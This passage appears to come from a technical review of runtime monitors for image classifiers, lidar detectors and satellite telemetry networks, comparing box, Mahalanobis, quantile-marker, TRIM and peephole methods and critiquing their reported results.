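Cheng solves this by storing a range for every training input instead of a single vector. The designer chooses a maximum change Δ and carries a lower and an upper bound through the layers. If the toy classifier's measurements can each be off by 0.05 m, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide has a height between 1.65 and 1.75 and a width between 0.45 and 0.55. Then h − w lies between 1.10 and 1.30, and 2w − h lies between −0.85 and −0.55, so a₂ stays at 0. The box must now include everything from 1.10 to 1.30, not just 1.20. In a pattern monitor,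 a unit whose range covers both on and off gets a wildcard that matches either.

This rules out some false alarms, because the monitor never warns about an input that is within Δ of a training input in every coordinate. The designer can apply Δ to the input or to the activations of an earlier layer. On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. For a camera that takes ten images per second, false alarms would drop from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds, which is still frequent. Cheng reports that detection of new conditions, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, stayed roughly the same, but gives no rates. Some other monitors in the study raised no false alarms but hardly any true ones.

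The guarantee also means that if an attacker changes the network's answer by altering a training image by less than Δ, the monitor will not raise a warning. The computed bounds are usually wider than the true range, especially after several layers, so the monitor also accepts some inputs that differ from the training images by more than Δ.

### Distance from a class centre

A box treats each unit separately, so it cannot register an unusual combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance can. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a monitor. If f(x) is the activation vector for input x, μ_c is the mean vector of the training examples in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

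D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

(This is the squared distance. Lee and colleagues use the same quantity with a minus sign, as a measure of confidence.)

Take a class centred at (3, 3), in which both units have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so that they tend to rise and fall together. Then

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For two new inputs, the score is:

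- At (4, 4), the difference from the centre is (1, 1) and D = (1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1)/0.36 = 1.1.
- At (4, 2), the difference is (1, −1) and D = (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/0.36 = 10.

Both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the centre, and a box from 1 to 5 on each unit would accept both. Only the second input breaks the pattern in which the two units' activations rise and fall together.

A peephole's cluster likelihoods contain the same expression, but this monitor reports the distance, which the peephole's memberships discard.

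The basic version needs class labels for the training data but no abnormal examples. Lee and colleagues add two refinements. The first slightly changes each input to make it look more normal, which tends to have a larger effect on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones but requires an extra backward pass through the network. The second takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, using weights that a small classifier learns from normal and abnormal examples.

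They tested these methods on a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, output confidence detected 32.5% of the unfamiliar ones, the basic distance detected 54.5%, and the distance with both refinements detected 96.4%.

However, the refined version had 1,000 house-number images for tuning. When the researchers tuned it on adversarially altered familiar images instead, the share caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and from 91.9% to 41.9% for a network trained on the 100-class version of the dataset. The paper's claim that performance holds up without unfamiliar examples is true of many of its dataset pairs but not of these. The lower figures are more relevant to a team that does not know what its system will encounter.

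The distance also has no guarantee, because it relies on each class forming a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in several ImageNet classifiers, the lengths of the activation vectors varied far more than this assumption allows, and an image with a short vector got a low distance even if it was unfamiliar. Plain images, such as a solid black square, often produce short vectors. The monitor failed on 5, 10 or 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, depending on the model.

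Dividing every vector by its length first removed all of these failures. Over 44 models and five sets of unfamiliar photographs, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% (again with 95% of familiar images accepted), and 41 of the models improved. But the correction can discard useful evidence. In the toy classifier, it turns both the person's (1.2, 0) and the poplar's (6, 0) into (1, 0), so the monitor would miss the poplar.

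### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network can handle unusual inputs correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* tested whether monitors could detect a CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.327, worse than chance, so mistakes tended to be closer to a class centre than correct answers. The paper's own monitor, a small network trained to predict errors, had an average AUC of 0.79 over three training runs. The individual scores were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one run did no better than chance.

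There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Output confidence scored only 0.505 in the same test, whereas Manovi measured 0.90 for it on another image classifier. The paper also takes its training errors and test errors from the validation set, without describing how it kept them apart. When the author removed one of the spectral components, the AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.958, although the versions had trained for different lengths of time.

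Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, deal with the difference between unusual inputs and errors by using separate monitors. They argue that a warning based on activations cannot reveal whether the input was strange or the network misread it. Their system for detecting runways during landing therefore runs three checks in order:

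1. Position sensors show whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach path.
2. Four image properties, including brightness and saturation, show whether the picture resembles the training data.
3. After the network has run, a box monitor compares its last-layer values with those from correct detections in training.

Warnings from the first two checks are easy to understand, although neither check reads activations. That leaves the box monitor with the harder cases, where the flight path and the picture both seem normal.

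### Quantile markers

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, used far fewer numbers to detect both flipped memory bits and degraded images. They observed that a harmful bit flip typically makes a few activations enormous, while noise, blur or poor contrast shifts many activations a little.

The monitor first adds up the activations in each channel of a layer, where a channel contains one filter's responses at every position in the image. It then takes eleven quantile markers of these sums: the minimum, the maximum and the nine deciles in between. For example, if five channels have sums of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a bit flip that turns the 6 into 6,000 raises the maximum but leaves the median at 4, while noise that adds 0.5 to every sum raises both.

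Next, the monitor compares each marker with its lowest and highest values on fault-free images. A decision tree, a series of threshold checks, then classifies the input as normal or as showing noise, blur, low contrast or a memory fault.

For the object detector YOLOv3, the full version used 825 markers from 75 layers. It caught 98.4% of the faults that changed the output, and 96.1% of its alarms were correct. With only two markers, from two layers, the figures were 96.7% and 93.4%. One marker usually has to be near the end of the network, because the markers can't detect a fault that occurs after the last one. The other works best in the first half, where it helps to distinguish bad images from memory faults. The reduced version added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors. The percentage increase was larger on smaller networks, at 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet.

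An operator could receive a message such as "memory fault: largest channel sum in layer 74 far above its range". This falls between a raw anomaly score and a labelled summary. The markers have no semantic tags and don't describe the scene, but the alarm is short, identifies a type of fault and follows from rules that a person can check.

The names depend on examples, as they do for a peephole, so the designer has to inject each type of fault to train the tree. A type left out may get the wrong name or none. The monitor also misses changes that rearrange activations within a channel, because their sum stays the same.

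The success rates look better than they would in service, because the test data contained about two faulty cases for every fault-free one. If the ratio was exactly two to one, the figures for two markers imply a false alarm on about 14% of fault-free images. Memory faults are rare in normal operation, so nearly all the alarms there would be false.

### Following activations over time

The monitors described so far assess each input separately, but a car's view of a cyclist usually worsens over several moments, for example as a parked van comes between them. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) therefore designed a monitor that uses short sequences. TRIM estimates the probability that CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in three dimensions from laser scanner (lidar) data, has missed an object. Missed objects are hard to detect from the network's output because they may leave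 nothing there to check.

TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations in each channel of the chosen layers. The best version reads two early blocks of the network, which have 384 channels in total, giving 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds.

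Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 recorded driving scenes and tested it on 150 others. They counted a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car, which happened in about 15% of the test frames. The results were:

| Monitor | AUC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 0.957 |
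| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| TRIM, current frame only | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |

Output confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects overall, which raises the top score. Reading activations clearly helps. Adding earlier frames helps much less, though a version that read three layers improved by a similar amount, from 0.679 to 0.692. The paper compared seven combinations of layers on the test scenes and reports the best as its main result, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

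In 1,000 frames like those in the test, about 153 would contain a missed object. To catch 145 of these frames, TRIM would also raise an alarm on about 643 of the other 847. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. With a threshold that catches half of these frames, 27% of the alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as one source of evidence among several.

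The monitor can also predict errors shortly before they occur. Its three-layer version had an AUC of 0.697 for errors half a second later and 0.668 for errors 2.5 seconds later. Part of this predictive ability may come from the fact that an object missed now is likely to be missed again in the next frame.

TRIM runs very quickly. Its small network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card. But TRIM comes with no guarantee, and its output does not identify which object is missing or where it is. The tests cover only one detector and one dataset.

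### Size and readability

Raw-activation monitors can be small. A layer with 25,088 activations often has 512 channels, and Lee and colleagues average each channel over the image before computing distances. The table below assumes 512 such averages, ten classes, one box per class and four bytes per number, except for the quantile markers and TRIM, which appear in their published form. For comparison, the last row shows a peephole with 50 directions, 50 clusters and ten tags, computed from the same 512 averages.

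| Monitor | What the operator sees | What the system stores | What the designer needs besides ordinary training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | A warning that the pattern is new for the predicted class | One decision diagram per class, of variable size | Class labels |
| Boxes | A warning, and which units left their range | 10,240 numbers (41 kB) | Class labels |
| Cheng's robust box | The same | 1,024 numbers (4 kB), with one box for all classes | A choice of Δ |
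| Mahalanobis distance | A distance and the nearest class | About 136,000 numbers (0.55 MB) | Class labels, plus abnormal examples to weight several layers |
| Two quantile markers | A fault type and the rule that led to it | Four reference values and a small decision tree | Injected faults |
| TRIM | The probability of a missed object | About 419,000 numbers (1.7 MB) | Frames marked with the detector's misses |
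| Peephole | A share for each tag | About 93,000 numbers (0.37 MB) | Tagged examples |

Peepholes do not always need less storage than monitors that read raw activations. Boxes need about a ninth as much as a peephole, and the Mahalanobis distance needs about one and a half times as much.

With a raw monitor, it can be easy to see what triggered an alarm but hard to tell what the alarm means. A box monitor, for example, can report that unit 212 reached 3.4 when its highest value in training was 2.1. Tracing a peephole's "step fault" tag back to its cause takes more work, since the tag depends on a projection, 50 clusters and a table of frequencies. But the box monitor's report does not show what unit 212 responds to, which is why Dario and colleagues consider rules about individual units uninformative for the safety of the whole system. To interpret the alarm, an engineer would have to look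 up which training inputs activate unit 212 most strongly, and those inputs may have nothing obvious in common.

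## Benchmark tests on image classifiers

The most detailed comparisons between peepholes and other monitors use image classifiers. A score computed from peepholes detects corrupted images and some attacks better than the other monitors do. It is slightly worse than plain output confidence at detecting the network's ordinary mistakes, and on some unfamiliar images it does much worse than a Mahalanobis detector that was exposed to similar images beforehand. Nearly all the results come from the University of Bologna, and none of the experiments isolates the tags' contribution.

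### Nine directions from one layer

Manovi and colleagues began in 2024 with a single layer of VGG8b, a small eight-layer convolutional network. They used two datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

Two checks determined how many singular directions to keep. One was the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match between clusters and classes. The other replaced the layer's weights with their truncated version and measured the network's accuracy. Both levelled off at about nine directions. Manovi reports that nine of 1,024 directions kept the index at 0.95 or higher and cost less than 0.1% in accuracy on both datasets. (An appendix to the thesis lists the layer with 512 units, which would leave at most 512 directions to choose from. The reduction is large either way.)

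Nine is also the smallest number of dimensions in which ten points can all be the same distance apart, so it is a natural result for a layer that separates ten classes. The test confirms that the truncated layer keeps the information needed to classify ordinary images, but it does not show whether the layer also keeps signs that an image is unfamiliar.

### Why agreement does not show that an answer is correct

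This early monitor, with its one cluster per class, warns if the nearest cluster disagrees with the network's answer. There are four possible outcomes:

| Network's answer | Nearest cluster agrees | Nearest cluster disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No warning needed, none given | False alarm |
| Wrong | Missed error | Error caught |

Missed errors are hard to avoid with this design because the clusters and the network's output depend on almost the same information. If a photograph of a cat produces activations typical of a dog, the network will classify it as "dog" and the nearest cluster will probably be "dog" too. Manovi accepts this and describes agreement between the two as a guarantee of internal consistency, not correctness.

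Suppose a network misclassifies 80 of 1,000 images. The monitor warns when the nearest cluster's label differs from the network's answer, which happens for 30 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. Three out of five warnings are then justified, but the monitor misses 50 of the 80 mistakes.

On both datasets, the most common outcome was a correct answer with agreement. The other outcomes mostly involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs or shirts and tops. Their exact proportions are hard to interpret because the thesis defines one category as wrong answers with agreement but later counts it as disagreement.

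Manovi also blended pairs of images, for example gradually turning a sandal into a coat. The network's confidence switched abruptly from one class to the other, which for the sandal and coat happened when the coat made up 40% to 50% of the blend. The memberships computed from the clusters changed smoothly and began to fall earlier. Manovi interprets this as earlier awareness of ambiguity.

However, rescaling the network's own scores can produce the same effect. Suppose the gap between two class scores falls steadily from 10 to −10 as one image replaces the other. When the second image makes up 30% of the blend, the gap is 4 and the softmax confidence is 0.98. Dividing every score by five reduces the gap to 0.8 and the confidence to 0.69. The confidence curve is now smooth and falls early, but it contains no new information. AUC is a fairer test because it measures how well a monitor ranks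 risky inputs above safe ones.

### Evidence maps and the consistency score

An evidence map has one row per tag and one column per layer's peephole. Here, the tags are the classifier's own classes. For each class, the designer computes a prototype by averaging the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and with reliable confidence, then rescaling each column to sum to one.

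The consistency score is the cosine similarity between an input's map P and the prototype R of the class that the network predicted:

s = Σ PₜₗRₜₗ / (√(Σ Pₜₗ²) · √(Σ Rₜₗ²))

The sums run over every tag t and every layer ℓ. No entry is negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means the two maps have the same proportions.

Here is a small example with three layers and two classes. Each cell gives the share for "cat" followed by the share for "dog", and the network has labelled both images "cat":

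| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for "cat" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 | |
| Image A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Image B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.72 |

Image B gets a lower score because its first two layers favour "dog", although its last layer supports the network's answer.

The formula does not give every layer the same weight. A column that puts everything on one class has a squared length of 1, while a column spread evenly over 100 classes has a squared length of only 0.01. Early layers tend to have spread-out columns, so a few late layers can dominate a score that nominally covers the whole network. (Where the thesis discusses computing costs, it describes a different version that calculates one cosine per layer and then combines them. That version could avoid the imbalance.)

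For a photograph of a sunflower, ViT-B16's map had a secondary streak of support for "bee", and so did the sunflower prototype. Manovi suggests that the network learned the association from pictures in which flowers and insects appear together. An entry for "bee" is therefore no evidence that the picture contains a bee.

### The main comparison

Manovi's larger experiment used VGG16 and ViT-B16, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. The monitor used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B16, so the full evidence maps had 1,300 and 2,500 entries respectively, too many for an operator to read during an alarm. The consistency score condenses each map into one number, but a low score doesn't show which tags or layers were responsible.

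The comparison included three methods that use only the network's output probabilities: plain output confidence, DOC and Rel-U. Another method, feature squeezing, filters the image in several ways, runs the network again on each filtered copy and compares the outputs.

The last competitor was a Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from several layers, in two versions. According to Capelli and colleagues, who used the same pair, both versions need abnormal examples to learn how much weight to give each layer. The supervised version gets them from the dataset on which it is later tested, so they treat its results as an upper bound. The other version gets them from a different dataset. Manovi calls this version unsupervised and says it relies only on the geometry of the activations. If the thesis used the detector that Capelli and colleagues describe, the name "unsupervised" is misleading,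 and learning from the wrong kind of abnormal example may explain some of this version's poor results.

### Ordinary mistakes

The first task was to separate correct from incorrect answers on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

| Method | AUC: VGG16 | AUC: ViT-B16 | FPR@95: VGG16 | FPR@95: ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Output confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
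| DOC | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Rel-U | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Output confidence had a higher AUC than the consistency score on both networks, and on VGG16 the consistency score had the lowest AUC of the five methods. With 10,000 test images, sampling noise in these AUCs should be around 0.005, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.03 and 0.04.

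Manovi calls the consistency score competitive, which is fair for FPR@95 because the score is level with the best methods there. But no method does very well on that measure. Correct answers are presumably the positive class, since every method produces a measure of confidence. If so, a threshold that accepts 95% of VGG16's correct answers also accepts 64% of its wrong ones.

These results therefore give no reason to replace output confidence if a team only wants to catch ordinary mistakes. The two scores use partly different information, so they might work better together than separately, but Manovi leaves this to future work.

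### Corrupted images

The second task used CIFAR-100C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to the test images at five levels of severity. The monitor had to separate corrupted images from clean ones. The table gives the AUC at each level, and the "lead" rows show the difference between the consistency score and the supervised Mahalanobis detector:

| Network and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
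|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, consistency score | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| VGG16, supervised Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, lead | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| VGG16, output confidence | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B16, consistency score | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B16, supervised Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
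| ViT-B16, lead | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B16, output confidence | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The consistency score was most uniformly successful here, with the highest AUC at every corruption level on both networks, even though the Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of supervision. Its lead over the Mahalanobis detector roughly halves between the mildest and the most severe level, and so does its lead over output confidence on VGG16. This contradicts the thesis's claim that the margin grows as corruption gets worse.

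A larger lead at mild levels is arguably more useful, because it could help a monitor detect a fogged lens or an ageing sensor before the damage becomes obvious. An AUC of 0.70 is too low to judge a single image, but a monitor can average its score over many images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the images are independent, averaging 25 scores raises an AUC of 0.70 to above 0.99, but raises output confidence's AUC from 0.59 to only 0.87. Neighbouring frames from a camera are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

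The tests count a warning about a slightly blurred image as a success even if the network classifies that image correctly. The results therefore show that the consistency score responds to degraded images, but not how often a warning coincides with a wrong answer.

### Unrelated images

For a more extreme shift, Manovi mixed the CIFAR-100 test images with photographs of places (Places365) or of house numbers (SVHN). The AUC for telling them apart was:

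| Method | Places, VGG16 | Places, ViT-B16 | House numbers, VGG16 | House numbers, ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Output confidence | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| DOC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Rel-U | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, "unsupervised" | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

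The consistency score beat output confidence by only 0.01 to 0.03. The supervised Mahalanobis detector was far better on places. With VGG16, it ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly, compared with 16 in 100 for the consistency score. The detector's "unsupervised" version did worse than chance on the same images.

How much the 0.99 matters depends on what a team knows in advance. If the team knows which abnormal inputs are likely and has examples of them, as with a camera that regularly ices over, a detector trained on those examples could be much better than a peephole. If the inputs are unknown, the team can't train such a detector, so the 0.99 doesn't apply. But 0.44 is not a fair estimate of how well raw activations can work in that case either. Capelli and colleagues describe a basic Mahalanobis detector that reads only the activations just before the class scores and needs no abnormal examples.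 Manovi's results tables omit this detector, and they also omit the correction for vector length that helped most of the models Müller and Hein tested in 2025.

Image size may also have made the places dataset easier to detect. The thesis lists CIFAR-100 and house-number images at 32 × 32 pixels and places images at 256 × 256, while both networks take 224 × 224 inputs. Unless Manovi first shrank the places images to 32 × 32, the familiar CIFAR-100 images would have been blurry enlargements and the places images sharp, so a detector could have separated them by sharpness alone. This would help explain why the supervised Mahalanobis detector with VGG16 scored 0.99 on places but only 0.88 on house numbers.

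### Deliberately altered images

The last detection task used four standard attacks, known as BIM, PGD, CW and DeepFool. Manovi applied them to images that the network had classified correctly and tuned them to succeed 95% to 98% of the time. The AUC for separating altered images from clean ones was:

| Network and method | BIM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, consistency score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
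| VGG16, output confidence | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| VGG16, feature squeezing | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| VGG16, Mahalanobis, supervised | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| VGG16, Mahalanobis, "unsupervised" | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| ViT-B16, consistency score | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B16, output confidence | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B16, feature squeezing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
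| ViT-B16, Mahalanobis, supervised | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B16, Mahalanobis, "unsupervised" | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The consistency score came first in four of the eight tests, namely BIM, PGD and CW on VGG16 and CW on ViT-B16. The supervised Mahalanobis detector won both DeepFool tests and shared first place with the other version for PGD on ViT-B16. Feature squeezing narrowly won BIM on ViT-B16. (DOC and Rel-U, which the table leaves out, won none.)

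Output confidence failed on BIM and PGD because these attacks tend to make the network overconfident in a wrong prediction. CW and DeepFool usually leave it less confident, so a simple confidence threshold works fairly well against them. When an attack changes the predicted class, the consistency score uses the new class's prototype for comparison, but some layers may still have peepholes typical of the original class. This mismatch can help reveal the attack.

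In one ViT-B16 example, the PGD attack left the output confidence at 0.9996, while the consistency score fell from 0.86 to 0.28. But an appendix gives 0.91 and 0.72 for what is supposed to be the same example, so the results for whole datasets are more reliable.

The consistency score and the Mahalanobis detector also have different weaknesses. On ViT-B16, the consistency score reached 0.99 against CW and 0.84 against PGD, while the supervised Mahalanobis detector reached 0.59 and 0.98. A system that can run both might use each to detect attacks that the other misses, though a second monitor would also add false alarms.

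Manovi aimed the alterations only at the classifier, so the results do not apply to an attacker who knows about the monitor and accounts for it. Capelli and colleagues raise this objection to filter-based detectors such as feature squeezing, but it applies equally to their own method until someone tests it against such an attacker.

### Running time and memory

Manovi measured the extra time per image on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor:

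| Method | VGG16 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| DOC | 0.00013 ms | 0.00013 ms |
| Rel-U | 0.0037 ms | 0.0036 ms |
| Consistency score | 2.6 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 23 ms | 75 ms |
| Feature squeezing | 270 ms | 280 ms |

The consistency score was about nine times as fast as the Mahalanobis detector on VGG16 and 50 times as fast on ViT-B16. But this version of the Mahalanobis detector computes gradients for every image, because it includes the small change to the input that Lee and colleagues introduced.

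The basic distance needs no gradients. It takes about 0.3 million multiplications for a layer with 512 channel averages and 100 classes, while the projection step alone takes 1.25 million for a peephole on VGG16's first dense layer. The table therefore shows that avoiding gradients saves a lot of time, but not that labelled summaries are generally faster than raw-activation monitors.

Memory could be a bigger obstacle than time on a small device. Multiplying the layer sizes in the thesis by the number of directions kept in each layer gives 2.3 billion numbers for the 13 projections of VGG16. Stored in full at four bytes each, they would take up about 9 gigabytes, roughly 17 times as much as the network's own weights. Almost all of this comes from the convolutional layers, whose inputs contain up to 1.6 million numbers. The projections for ViT-B16 take up only about 59 megabytes, excluding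 the clusters.

Manovi describes the setup as deliberately demanding and suggests reading fewer layers or filters. This would greatly reduce memory use, but all the detection results above come from the full set of layers.

### Labels, compression or depth

The consistency score combines compressed activations, class labels and many layers. Output confidence uses none of these, and the Mahalanobis detector differs in several other ways, including its use of abnormal examples. When the consistency score outperforms them, it is therefore unclear which component is responsible.

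The readable names do not affect the consistency score. Replacing "cat" and "dog" with "row 1" and "row 2" would leave every cosine the same. The class labels behind the names do affect the score, because they determine the tag frequencies and the choice of prototype, but raw-activation monitors can use class labels too, as box monitors do. So even if the consistency score clearly outperformed raw-activation monitors, that would not be evidence that readable output improves detection.

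An experiment could measure what each component contributes by removing them one at a time. Comparing cluster memberships instead of tag shares would remove the tags while keeping the compression and the layers. Scoring each corevector by its density under the mixture would remove the prototypes as well. Repeating each version with a single layer would show how much the additional layers help. Manovi's results tables contain none of these comparisons. The VGG8b test used a single layer, but it also used a different network and different datasets and reported no AUC, so it cannot replace the missing single-layer comparison.

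In a tuning step for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Manovi looked for settings at each of five layers that improved the classifier's accuracy by a fixed margin when the system rejected images whose peephole had no dominant class. The system had to reject 6.75% of the images using the last hidden layer, 10.6% using the layer before it, and 25% to 44% using the three convolutional layers before that. Late layers were therefore much better at identifying doubtful answers when used alone. The experiment does not show whether earlier layers add anything when combined with others.

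The tests are also limited because CIFAR-100 photographs are tiny and usually show one object, while a road scene contains many. The published figures do not show how much the results would vary if Manovi retrained the networks. Some clusters also contain very few images. For the last layer of ViT-B16, tuning set the number of clusters at 4,519 for 40,000 training images, or about nine images per cluster. In a cluster of that size, one odd image changes a tag's share by about 11 percentage points.

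### A smaller network

*Explaining Image Classification by Monitoring Layers activity* (Barrancos, 2025), a master's thesis at the Portuguese university ISCTE, applies peepholes to MobileNetV2, a lightweight classifier designed for phones. The thesis extends the method to a new network, but it is not an independent test, because Barrancos did the work at Bologna with guidance from two researchers who co-wrote the peephole papers, and a third co-supervised the thesis. Evidence from another research group would make the peephole results more convincing.

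Lehmann and Ebner are from a different university, Greifswald in Germany. In *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, they also cluster a classifier's activations layer by layer to judge individual images. Their work shares the general idea of the peephole experiments but does not replicate them.

Barrancos trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, where it classified 78% of images correctly, and measured how well each layer's clusters matched the classes. A cluster counted as representative if at least 80% of its images belonged to one class, and a class counted as represented if it had such a cluster. With 100 clusters, one of the layers shown in detail had no representative clusters. In another, 30% of the clusters were representative and 25% of the classes were represented, an average of 27.5%. Barrancos dropped every layer with an average below 5%, which left 31 of the 52.

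Even in the better of the two layers, 70% of the clusters had no class that made up at least 80% of their images. A peephole from a single layer like this will often divide its total among several classes, and its highest tag may be only slightly above the next.

Barrancos also tried 20 broader tags, such as "people" and "trees", and found the maps easier to interpret. The network's confidence also rose, in one case from 48% for "willow tree" to 75% for "trees". Part of that increase may come from adding up the probabilities of several kinds of tree, which can only raise the total.

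Two examples show how a map can help or mislead. MobileNetV2 labelled an oak "pine tree" with 95.05% confidence, but "oak tree" had the largest total across the layers of the evidence map. An operator who saw the map would have had a reason to doubt the answer and would also have seen the correct one. In the other example, the network correctly identified a sunflower with only 27.81% confidence, but the tag with the largest total was "lobster". Barrancos chose the examples as illustrations and judged the maps by eye, without measuring detection rates, so we can't tell which kind of case is more common.

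## Fault injection and recorded telemetry from satellites

The tags in the satellite study name the shape of a fault or the reaction wheel where it occurred. Unlike the tags in the image tests, they describe something the network does not output. Capelli and colleagues tested the satellite tags by adding artificial faults to recorded telemetry, so they knew the right tag in every case. The peepholes identified most fault shapes when a fault affected all the wheels, but were much less reliable at finding a single faulty wheel.

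### What fixed limits miss

A reaction wheel is a heavy disc driven by an electric motor. When the motor speeds up the disc in one direction, the satellite turns slowly in the other, so it can point a camera without using fuel. Three wheels are enough to turn a satellite about all three axes, and many satellites carry a fourth as a spare.

Engineers call the system that protects a satellite "fault detection, isolation and recovery", or FDIR. Isolation means finding the part responsible, and recovery might mean switching to the spare wheel. Manca, Campagna and colleagues write in *Toward comprehensive AI-based onboard FDIR* that usually only detection happens on the satellite, and operators on the ground do the rest. A tag such as "wheel 2" would move part of the isolation step on board.

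The software typically detects faults by comparing each telemetry channel with a fixed minimum and maximum. These checks are easy to verify, but according to a report for the European Space Agency (ESA), they rely on engineers having foreseen every failure and set every threshold correctly.

Fixed limits also treat each channel separately. Suppose a healthy wheel's motor current rises in step with its speed, and both are scaled so that their permitted range is 0 to 1. A current of 0.8 at a speed of 0.2 suggests that friction is holding the wheel back, yet both readings are within their limits. A slowly wearing bearing might also raise the current at that speed from 0.2 to 0.4 over a year without triggering an alarm.

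*On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System* (Koch, Krstova and colleagues, 2023) describes a real failure of this kind. Temperatures across a satellite's payload rose steeply, in a combination very different from normal operation, but each stayed within its limits. The FDIR system did not react, and an electrical discharge seriously damaged the antenna.

### Limited contact with the ground

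Operators cannot always step in quickly. When engineers updated the software of Hera, an ESA mission to the Didymos asteroids, a signal took nearly eight minutes to travel one way, according to ESA's *Deep space software upgrade for Hera's asteroid visit* (2026). In October 2025, ESA reported that Hera was out of contact because it was behind the Sun. The Delft thesis *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* notes that small satellites increasingly produce more telemetry than they can send down or operators can inspect.

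In the reaction-wheel study, the system computes a peephole only after an alarm, so the satellite could send the whole window of telemetry instead, even though short summaries seem well suited to these conditions. Each window contains 256 numbers, or 1,024 bytes at four bytes each, while five tags take 20 bytes. With one false alarm per 1,000 windows, a million normal windows would produce about 1 megabyte of raw data, compared with 20 kilobytes of tags. Engineers on the ground could analyse the raw data with much more computing power.

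Saving bandwidth is therefore a fairly weak reason to label wheel faults on board. The case for on-board labelling is stronger when the satellite has to respond, or decide which other data to save, before its next contact with the ground.

### An autoencoder trained on normal telemetry

An autoencoder's encoder turns the input into a vector of latent values, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that vector. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should rebuild abnormal inputs badly, which raises the anomaly score (here the average squared error).

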